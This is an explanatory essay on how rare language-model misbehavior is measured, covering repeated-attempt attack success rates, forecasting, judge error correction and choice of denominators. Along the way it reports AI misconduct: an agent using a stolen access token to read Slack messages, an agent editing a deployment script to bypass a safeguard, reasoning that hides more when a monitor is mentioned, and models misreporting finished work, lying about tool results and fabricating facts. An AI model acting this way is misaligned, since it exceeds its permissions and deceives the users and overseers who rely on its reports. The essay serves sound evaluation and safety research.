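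Their main example is an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an existing one, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. For their own method, Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses per prompt, had a scoring model pick the most promising one, and judged that. For the existing method, they judged a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful response has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 attempts. If all the prompts had the same probability, about 0.6% per attempt would be enough for a success rate of 89%.

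Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the sampling on 100 prompts to find out how much of the reported effect came from how attempts were counted. They collected 49 responses per prompt at each of the study's 49 settings and at two higher temperatures. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the at-least-once rate for 49 attempts rose sharply with temperature.

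The two rates diverged because temperature changed how failures were spread across prompts. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to fail, but more of the prompts that had almost never failed began to fail occasionally. For example, if 20 of 100 prompts always fail at a low temperature and the others never do, both rates are 20%. If those 20 fail 60% of the time at a higher temperature and the other 80 fail 10% of the time, the one-attempt rate is still 20%, but the rate for 49 attempts is over 99%.

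The one-attempt rate doesn't always stay flat as temperature rises. It increased more clearly for the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat. Both models are also old, but the argument about counting doesn't depend on either of them because it follows from the formula.

Chouldechova and colleagues also found that repeating unmodified prompts can score about as well as a sophisticated attack. In another group's comparison of 17 attack methods, Llama 2 7B Chat gave a harmful response to 31% of 160 unmodified prompts when each was tried once. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried the same prompts 50 times each at temperature 2, 83% of them drew a harmful response at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and many had scored below 60%. The 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable because different judges were used.

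The number of attempts can change which attack method ranks higher. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attack methods on GPT-4.1 mini. The method with the lower success rate on one attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th attempt.

Readers often can't spot these mismatches because researchers use the same names for different measures. Some use "Top-1" for the at-least-once rate, and others for the average rate of the single most successful attack. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, correcting a comparison afterwards is often impossible without very detailed logs. The existing logs weren't sufficient, so they ran their own experiments.

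### Fifteen attempts in the GPT-6 Astra card

The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports results that combine attempts in several ways. One result comes from a test by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The test covers indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in a web page, file or tool result to redirect an agent. OpenAI reports estimated success rates of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol "across 15 attempts per scenario" on a set of 1,810 attacks. Each rate is the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the behaviors that the attacks are meant to cause.

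If every scenario were equally vulnerable, the 15-attempt results of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol would correspond to 0.59% and 2.1% per attempt. Those are the lowest one-attempt rates consistent with the results. The highest are 8.5% and 27.0%, which would mean that attacks always succeed in some scenarios and never in the rest. OpenAI's chart also shows the rates for 1 and 10 attempts, but the text gives only the rate for 15. Someone who read 8.5% as the chance that a single attack works could overestimate it by a factor of 14. OpenAI specifies that Astra had safeguards enabled but does not say whether Sol did, so safeguards may account for some of the improvement.

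OpenAI reports the results of its own indirect prompt injection tests as an average over single queries. The share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, presumably from Sol to Astra, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. In Gray Swan's test, it fell only about threefold. The different ways of counting probably explain little of this gap. If all of OpenAI's attacks were equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would still be 14 times as high for Sol as for Astra. The gap more likely comes from differences between the attacks used in the two tests.

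OpenAI uses a third method for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In one test, automated attackers adjust their strategy over several turns, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts. OpenAI calls the result a worst-case success rate, which equals 100% minus the at-least-once rate.

### Forecasting from few attempts

Even an evaluation with thousands of attempts samples far fewer responses than a popular product generates, so it can miss failures that will happen every day after release. Several groups have tried to forecast these failures from small tests.

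Feng and colleagues keep the prompts fixed and extrapolate to more attempts. They assume that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts. For large numbers of attempts N, the share of prompts that have never failed shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α comes from the fit. Suppose 60% of prompts have failed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The remaining 40% would shrink to about 16% by 1,000 attempts, so the forecast is that 84% of prompts will have failed by then.

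In their tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) The method uses a beta distribution, which doesn't allow for a group of prompts that never fail, so the forecast eventually approaches 100%. If only 2% of the prompts can fail, as in the earlier example, a long-range forecast would be far too high.

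Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to more prompts instead. They estimate the failure probability p of each test prompt and use the ten highest to predict the highest probability in a larger set. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and then extend the line.

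For example, suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that it shrinks by a quarter again, to 2.25, with the next tenfold increase in prompts, and so on. The forecast is 10^(−2.25), or 0.56%, for 1 prompt in 10,000, and about 2.1% for 1 in 100,000. A developer with 1,000 test prompts could therefore predict that a deployment with 100,000 will include a prompt that fails about once in 50 attempts.

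The forecast requires the test prompts to come from the same source as the deployment prompts, and the highest scores to follow a Gumbel tail, a pattern that is common but not guaranteed. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, a different test sample can change the forecast considerably.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 test prompts to make forecasts for up to 90,000, or 500,000 in the last row of the table below. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword rather than of any harmful answer. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors. The simpler method assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution.

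| What they forecast | Typical error | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any prompt | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one attempt per prompt | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The errors are large, but 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten. Some very bad forecasts must therefore have raised the average. The first-row forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a forecast that is too high is safer than one that is too low.

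The method did better in a smaller test that sampled actual responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its forecasts of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were larger. Jones and colleagues also tested whether system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned answers, such as power-seeking ones, to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the share of system prompts that did so were typically off by a factor of 11. No test covered a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, so the accuracy of a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion is unknown.

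### Measuring very small probabilities

These forecasts need a probability for each test prompt, and measuring a small probability can take thousands of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,000 attempts at each of 313 harmful requests with five open models. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response.

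| Model | One attempt, temperature 0 | 10,000 attempts, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The change in temperature may account for some of the increase. Still, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe after one attempt but clearly differ after 10,000.

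To avoid making so many attempts, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, and sample k outputs from the altered version. Each flagged output then counts according to how likely the original model was to write it:

p ≈ (1/k) × sum over flagged outputs of [P_original(output) / P_altered(output)]

If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The altered version must be able to produce every output that the original can, and the judge must be right about which ones are harmful. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

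Angell and colleagues checked their results against brute-force estimates from the 10,000 ordinary attempts. Importance sampling matched those estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests whose brute-force estimate was zero, so it provides little evidence about the smallest probabilities.

A precise estimate of the probability of a harmful response to one wording of a request may not apply to another wording. A different model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and some probabilities changed by several orders of magnitude, although the rewrites were not designed to be more effective. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewrite. In a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully at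 least once in 100 attempts for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the riskiest rewrites.

They then used 30% of the rewrites to predict the risk in the other 70%. If a share F of the test prompts have a failure probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 − F^n. The predictions were close, but a random split would usually put rewrites of the same request in both groups, which made the test fairly easy. The formula also can't predict failure probabilities higher than any in the test set, though Jones and colleagues' line can. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates as the line's input.

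*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on closed models because it needs only their responses. It generates random prompts from the vocabulary of another model, keeps those with the most extreme responses, and searches near them for prompts with still more extreme ones. If a tenth of the prompts pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and a tenth of those pass a third, the probability of passing all three is 0.1%. The method can use as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model writes excessively long responses. Eshra and colleagues tried it on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models. The results apply only to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment.

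## Judges, thresholds and definitions of misbehavior

Each attempt needs a label, however an evaluator combines repeated attempts, so the judge's mistakes and definitions directly affect the reported rate. The mistakes matter most when the behavior is rare. If a model misbehaves in one response out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there will be about ten false alarms for every real case.

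### How a judge reaches a yes or no

A judge's label depends on its instructions, the parts of the transcript it can read, the threshold for flagging and any later check of the flags. In a study of simulated deployments, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the judge, with high reasoning effort and a fixed set of instructions for each behavior. The judge labeled only the last response in a conversation. It read the chain of thought when checking for deception and similar behavior, but not for disallowed content.

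Judges need the chain of thought to apply some definitions of misbehavior. Williams and colleagues count a fact as fabricated only if the model's reasoning indicates that it isn't true. A judge that sees only the answer may detect a false citation, but it can't check whether the reasoning identified it as false. Outside evaluators usually face this limitation, because companies rarely release raw reasoning. To estimate its effect, the researchers ran their simulation on WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, and hid the reasoning from the judge. The average error in forecasting deception and similar behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

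For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared judges that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Judges can often recognize highly destructive behavior from the actions alone, but deliberately poor work is harder to spot that way because it looks like an honest failure. However, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did, and telling Astra that a monitor is reading its reasoning can make it write less. A judge that relies on reasoning may therefore miss a larger share of misbehavior in Astra than in older models.

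Some judges answer yes or no, while others give a score that the evaluator turns into a yes or no with a cut-off. The evaluator may then sort the flagged responses by type, as OpenAI did with another classifier after a judge flagged responses from GPT-5 and o3 as deceptive. Sorting shows what kinds of behavior were flagged, but it doesn't remove false flags unless the second step can also reject them.

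Evaluators usually test a judge against human labels, which can also be wrong. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's judge of factual errors agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the reviewers did. Real errors that only the judge caught would count as false positives if it were scored against the reviewers' labels.

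### The correction for judge error

Two numbers describe how well a judge performs: its recall, which is the share of real cases it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of innocent cases it flags. Every flag comes from one of these two groups, so

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

flagged rate − false positive rate = true rate × (recall − false positive rate)

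and therefore

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. The correction requires a judge that does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, because otherwise its denominator is zero or negative.

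For example, suppose a judge with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 3% of responses. The true rate of misbehavior is (3% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or about 2.5%. Out of 10,000 responses, about 253 contain misbehavior, and the judge catches about 202 of them. It also wrongly flags about 97 of the other 9,747, for a total of about 300 flagged responses.

Missed cases lower the flagged rate and false alarms raise it. Lee and colleagues show that false alarms win when the true rate is below a certain threshold, which for a misbehavior judge is

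false positive rate / (false positive rate + 1 − recall)

For the judge in the example, the threshold is 1% / 21%, or about 4.8%. Most published misbehavior rates are far lower, so a judge like this one would usually overstate them.

Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, in which a language model labels a daily sample. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags false. With 90% recall, the measured rate would be 90% too high. By contrast, missing a tenth of the violations can lower the rate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes its judge's instructions to minimize false positives while keeping recall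 acceptable. Its rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate.

The correction can also produce negative rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar, with a false positive rate of 3.2% on a human-labeled test set. Any flagged rate below 3.2% would give a negative corrected rate, which the study replaces with zero. The 3.2% is uncertain because it comes from 3 errors on 94 dissimilar pairs, and the real value could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That uncertainty might be tolerable when measuring a common behavior, but it would be much larger than a rate of 0.1%.

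### What GPT-5's 2.1% could mean

OpenAI's deception rates for production-like conversations, about 2.1% for GPT-5 and 4.8% for o3, are based on a judge's flags. OpenAI had tested the judge on an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations and estimated that 81% of its flags were real cases (precision) and that it flagged 84% of real cases (recall).

If both numbers carried over to real traffic, the calculation would be short. Of the 2.1% flagged, 81% would be real, and those would be 84% of all the real cases:

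true rate = 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84 ≈ 2.0%

For o3 the same calculation gives about 4.6%. In both cases the false alarms and the missed cases nearly cancel.

Precision, however, doesn't normally carry over from a test set to real traffic, because it depends on how common the behavior is. With the same recall and false positive rate, a judge is less precise on traffic with few deceptive conversations than on a set full of them. OpenAI doesn't give the make-up of its internal set. The judge flagged 84% of the deceptive conversations with 81% precision, so if half of the set was deceptive, it also flagged about 20% of the innocent ones. At that rate, it would have flagged at least about 20% of real traffic, not 2.1%.

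The table repeats this reasoning for other possible sets, assuming that recall and the false positive rate were the same on real traffic.

| Share of the internal set that was deceptive | Implied false positive rate | True rate for GPT-5 | True rate for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 2.2% | about 0% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 4.9% | impossible | about 0% |
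| 50% | 19.7% | impossible | impossible |

Developers normally put plenty of positive examples in such a set so they have enough to measure recall. Probably more than 5% of the set was therefore deceptive. The innocent conversations in it were probably also harder to judge than ordinary ones, and OpenAI may have included near misses on purpose. If so, the false positive rate was lower on real traffic than in the set, but nobody outside the company can tell how much lower.

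Without a usable precision figure, the judge's flag rate and 84% recall only narrow the true rate to between 0% and 2.5%. The judge flagged 2.1% of real traffic, so its false positive rate there can't have been higher than 2.1%. If it was exactly 2.1%, every flag was false and the true rate was zero. If there were no false positives, the true rate was 2.1% / 0.84, or 2.5%. For o3, the range is 0% to 5.7%.

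The true rate probably isn't near zero, since GPT-5 readily misled users in OpenAI's tests with broken tools and missing images. But at least one type of flag is doubtful. The only category of deception in which GPT-5 did worse than o3 was deciding not to cite sources when its system prompt required them. OpenAI says many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite.

The comparison between the models is more reliable than either rate. If the judge made errors at the same rates on both models, false alarms added about the same amount to each figure, and removing them raises the ratio between them. o3's flagged rate is 2.3 times GPT-5's, but its true rate would be 2.6 times GPT-5's in the table's first row and about 3.5 times in the second.

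Checking a modest number of flags by hand would resolve most of this uncertainty. If people read 300 randomly chosen flags from the real traffic and confirmed 243, the estimated precision on that traffic would be 81%, give or take about 4 percentage points.

### Why 92% accuracy says little about o1

For o1, OpenAI reported only the judge's accuracy, measured on examples from o1-preview. Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, combines recall and the false positive rate in proportions that depend on the test set, so judges that differ on both can have the same accuracy. If 0.2% of o1's responses were deceptive, a judge that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate on those responses.

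An error rate of 8% can't have applied to o1's innocent responses, since the judge would then have flagged about 8,200 of the 102,443 chains of thought instead of 180. The false positive rate on those prompts was at most 0.18%. If it was about that low on the test set too, nearly all of the judge's errors there were missed cases, and its recall depends on how many deceptive examples the set contained:

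- If half of the examples were deceptive, recall was about 84%, and the true rate for o1 could be as high as 0.21%.
- If a tenth were deceptive, recall was about 20%, and the true rate could be as high as 0.88%.

At the other extreme, all 180 flags could be false and the true rate zero, although OpenAI's example of invented references makes that implausible. The 92% is therefore consistent with both a true rate well below the published 0.17% and one five times as high.

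Whether a flag is false also depends on the definition, as with the study plan that o1 refused to write. Dobi and colleagues report something similar at Pinterest, where false positives are usually borderline rather than harmless content. More accurate labeling doesn't help in such cases until someone decides what the definition covers.

### Severity cut-offs

The headline rates from OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks include only flags at severity 3 or above. OpenAI also reports how many tasks had flags at severity 1 or 2.

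| Severity of the flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | 30% |
| 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | none |

For Astra, flags at level 1 or 2 were about 200 times as common as flags at level 3 or above. If OpenAI had counted every flag, its headline result would have been that Astra misbehaves in one out of seven coding tasks, and the reported improvement over Sol would have been 30% instead of 53%.

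The cut-off makes sense because the levels describe very different conduct. Low-severity flags are mostly for conduct such as overstating confidence or success. In one level 3 case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. In another case, Astra changed a deployment script so that unreviewed code could bypass a safeguard. Still, someone who relies on an agent's reports of its own work may care more about the 13.62%.

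Level 4 is for behavior that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says the judge has only ever assigned it by mistake or in artificial tests of the judge, so every level 4 flag in real use so far has been a false positive.

Borderline cases add further uncertainty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a similar judge classified real internal transcripts, already labeled by OpenAI staff, ten times each. The judge scored the 21 transcripts labeled level 3 at 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. It did so only 69% of the time for the 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline, though it gave those at least a 2 in 98.2% of classifications. If many of the coding tasks were borderline, a slightly stricter or more lenient judge would have produced a count noticeably different from 34.

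The comparison between Astra and Sol also assumes that the judge catches the same share of cases from both. The judge looked for misalignment in the chain of thought, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so the judge's recall may be lower for Astra. For this to explain the whole drop from 73 flags to 34, recall for Astra would have to be less than half of recall for Sol. That seems unlikely for severe actions such as deleting cloud data, which show up in the tool calls. It is more plausible for low-severity deception, where the judge depends more on the model's reasoning.

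### Which behaviors are on the list

The deception rate for GPT-5.4 could correctly be given as 0.2% or 0.8% of responses, depending on what counts as deception. Williams and colleagues measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior in real ChatGPT traffic and gave the rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | What counts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Stating something as true when the reasoning indicates it isn't | 267.7 | 322.3 |
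| Misrepresenting work completion | Claiming to have done the task or answered the question when it hasn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or partial information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Doing arithmetic in the browser tool while appearing to search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
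| Claiming real-world experiences | Claiming to have done, owned or met something in the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Confirmation hacking | Asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 17.6 |
| Claiming background work | Telling the user that work is continuing when it isn't | 16.0 | 8.3 |

Counting only lies about tools would put GPT-5.4's rate at 0.21%. Adding misrepresented work and fabricated facts brings the sum to 0.79%, and the rates for all eight behaviors add up to 1.13%. These sums are upper limits, because one response can include several behaviors. A response in which the model invents a search result and then says it has finished the search might count toward three. The published rates show only that the share of responses with at least one of the eight behaviors is between 0.32%, the rate of the most common one, and 1.13%.

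The choice of which behaviors to sum can reverse the trend. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the summed rate fell by 45% for the last three behaviors but rose by 64% for fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking. A developer could accurately describe either result as a change in the rate of misleading behavior.

Misbehavior that isn't on the list may still be flagged, but with a lower score. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested this by rerunning the judge after removing each transcript's category, or nearly all the detail about it, from the judge's instructions. Of the cases that had scored 3, 95% still scored at least 2, but fewer than half still scored 3. A count that starts at level 3 would therefore tend to miss new kinds of severe misbehavior. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read transcripts at levels 3 and 4, though the company says it is developing a way to send them unusual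 cases from levels 1 and 2.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The built-in judge scored conversations only on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's voice and personalized the service. Human reviewers found 30 recurring problems, and half of them fit none of these three criteria. Problems outside the criteria included losing track of what was in the cart and mishandling the customer's confirmation of an order.

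The judge often flagged these problems. In a batch of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, and the judge scored all but one of those conversations as failures of brand voice. The official failure rate for the batch was still zero, because the software counted only technical faults and broken fixed rules, not the judge's scores.

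In another batch, of 100 conversations, the official result was also zero failures, although reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. The correction for judge error can't recover the true rate here, because the flagged rate, recall and false positive rate are all zero and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Zhang and colleagues studied one product and counted different things in different batches, so their "one in five" isn't a general estimate of how much judges miss. But the same problem could occur wherever a judge's notes contain more than its score can record.

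### Judges that change between reports

Judges change as companies rewrite their policies and replace the models that apply them. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones unless they appear in the same table. Williams and colleagues had to recompute GPT-5's failure rates on challenging prompts because the judges had changed since the GPT-5 card.

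Comparing the coding simulation results across cards could be misleading. In April 2026, OpenAI reported a severity 3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Astra's rate in September was 0.063%, about six times as high. But OpenAI had since expanded the judge's list from 6 categories to 11, and the tasks were different too, so it's impossible to tell from the two cards how much of the increase, if any, came from the models.

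Developers sometimes find an error in a judge after seeing a surprising score. On OpenAI's challenging prompts about hate, the failure rate was 5.7% for GPT-5.4 and 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and explained in a footnote that the score was caused by requests to translate text containing disallowed content, which its policies allow. The table still shows the original score with an asterisk, and OpenAI gives no corrected one. A reader who copies the table without the footnote would report that hateful output had more than doubled.

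That card may contain another error of this kind. GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal information from conversations caused false positives, possibly more for one model than the other. The card doesn't explain how, but removing a name or date might make a true statement look invented.

Two judges can also disagree because they check for different things. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI tested whether a monitor that reads the chain of thought could detect misbehavior that a second, task-specific judge had identified. The monitor's performance fell sharply on two sets of tests. Staff read the disagreements on one set and found that the monitor often flagged conduct that was broadly suspicious but wasn't the specific failure the other judge checked for. The published false positive rate included these flags. OpenAI dropped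 both sets from later cards until it could fix them.

A judge can change without its user's knowledge if the company that runs the model updates it. To detect this, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes setting aside a fixed collection of human-labeled outputs and having the judge rescore some of them at regular intervals. The outputs and human labels never change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs. When Li made the judge's instructions stricter, the method correctly identified the judge, rather than the product, as what had changed in 110 of 120 runs.

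Li's statistical test accounts for the evaluator's repeated checks of the results. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

### When the correction makes things worse

Lee and colleagues argue that, unlike other methods, the correction still works when misbehavior is more common in the labeled test set than in real traffic. This requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether a response is actually misbehavior, not on which model wrote it or what it was about.

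*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where that assumption fails. Two judge models graded exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen according to the answer key, but the raw labels from one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

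The correction failed because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The denominator of the formula, recall minus the false positive rate, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator. When Fiedler measured the judge's errors separately for each model, the correction no longer gave a high-confidence result in the wrong direction, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

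The same thing could happen with GPT-5 and o3, because OpenAI published a single precision and recall for the judge rather than separate figures for each model. Suppose that recall was 84% for both, but that the judge wrongly flagged 3% of o3's honest responses and none of GPT-5's. The true rates would then be 2.2% for o3 and 2.5% for GPT-5, making o3, the older model, the more honest one. Nothing in the card suggests a difference that large, and GPT-5's better results on OpenAI's other deception tests make it less likely. But the translation error shows that a judge's mistakes can affect one model more than another.

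An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from human labels on a random sample and uses the judge to refine them. In its simplest form,

true rate ≈ human rate in the sample + (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

If the judge flags 2.1% of all traffic, and flags 2.6% of a sample in which people find deception in 2.4%, the estimate is 1.9%. A refined version gives the judge less weight when it agrees poorly with the human labels. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) finds that such methods give more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction from the same data. In Fiedler's biology test, the refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

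This approach needs new human labels for every model, and it isn't practical for very rare behavior. A random sample of 5,000 GPT-5 responses might contain about 100 deceptive ones, but a sample of 5,000 Astra coding tasks would contain only about three at severity 3, if the judge's rate is right.

### Spending human labels where they help

A confidence interval based only on the number of responses leaves out the uncertainty about the judge. Lee and colleagues add it. Written for a misbehavior judge, with q for the flagged rate, t for the corrected rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

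[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − f)²

Here n is the number of responses judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of innocent and real cases that people labeled to test the judge.

A judge like GPT-5's might flag 2.1% of 100,000 responses. If people had tested it on 1,000 innocent and 1,000 deceptive responses and found a false positive rate of 0.5% and a recall of 84%, the corrected rate would be 1.9%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 2.4%. About 95% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so labeling more innocent responses would narrow the interval, while judging another million responses would barely change it. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot to decide how to divide the labels between the two groups.

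Dobi and colleagues estimate their judge's error rates on labeled examples drawn the same way as the traffic they measure, because a convenient test set may contain easier or harder cases. Fiedler recommends that reports state whether a rate is corrected, give the judge's error rates with confidence intervals, and, for any comparison between models, show whether those error rates differ. If they differ, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a method that gives a better-looking estimate.

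For the rarest behavior, it may be easier to have people check every flag. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) does this in a different field, using a model to search police crash reports for documented pregnancies and harm to fetuses. Only about one report in 1,000 is a real case, so almost any false positive rate would make a corrected count meaningless. The study therefore narrows the reports to a group in which 78% are real cases, applies the correction only within that group, and has people check every positive and borderline report.

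OpenAI could do the same with its coding simulation. Astra and Sol together had 107 flags at severity 3 or above, few enough for a small team to read in full. Checking them would measure the flags' precision instead of assuming it, and reading a sample of the level 2 flags would show how many severe cases had been scored just below the cut-off. The Astra card describes four of Astra's 34 flagged cases but doesn't give the number that people confirmed.

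## What is counted and what is left out

After the judge labels the outputs, the evaluator has to choose a denominator by deciding what counts as one case and which cases to include. The same labels can therefore produce different rates, even if the judge made no mistakes.

### Responses, conversations and users

Suppose a log contains 1,000 conversations with 10 responses each, and the judge flags 20 of the 10,000 responses. The misbehavior rate per response is 0.2%. The rate per conversation is also 0.2% if all 20 flagged responses come from two conversations, but it is 2% if they come from 20 different conversations.

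Suppose the conversations came from 200 users who had five conversations each. One user could have received all 20 flagged responses, or 20 users could have received one each.

| Unit of count | Cases in the log | Lowest possible rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Conversations | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Users | 200 | 0.5% | 10% |

If the flags were scattered at random, the conversation rate would be close to 2%, because 20 flags spread over 1,000 conversations would rarely fall in the same one. A much lower rate would show that the flags cluster. The two rates are related by

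conversation rate = response rate × responses per conversation / flags per affected conversation

If the 20 flags fall in five conversations, each affected conversation has four on average, and the conversation rate is 0.2% × 10 / 4, or 0.5%. If conversations differ in length, "responses per conversation" is the average, and the conversation rate can be lower than the response rate. For example, if one very long conversation contained all 20 flags, the conversation rate would be 0.1%.

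The best unit depends on what the rate is for. A company estimating how many flagged responses its staff will have to review needs to count responses. For a behavior like encouraging emotional dependence, the number of users matters more, because 20 such responses to one person are a different problem from one response to each of 20 people.

A user rate also needs a time period, since people who use a model for longer have more chances to see a failure. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 responses, so someone who received 1,000 responses in a year would get about three with fabricated facts on average. If every response carried the same independent risk, 96% of such users would get at least one, but the share would be lower if fabrications were clustered among certain users.

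Williams and colleagues report rates per 100,000 responses, but their list of data sources counts conversations, about 700,000 of them for GPT-5.4. The numbers are compatible because the researchers judged only one response from each sampled conversation. The share of conversations that contain a fabricated fact is probably higher than the reported 322 per 100,000 responses, since many conversations also contain responses that weren't judged.

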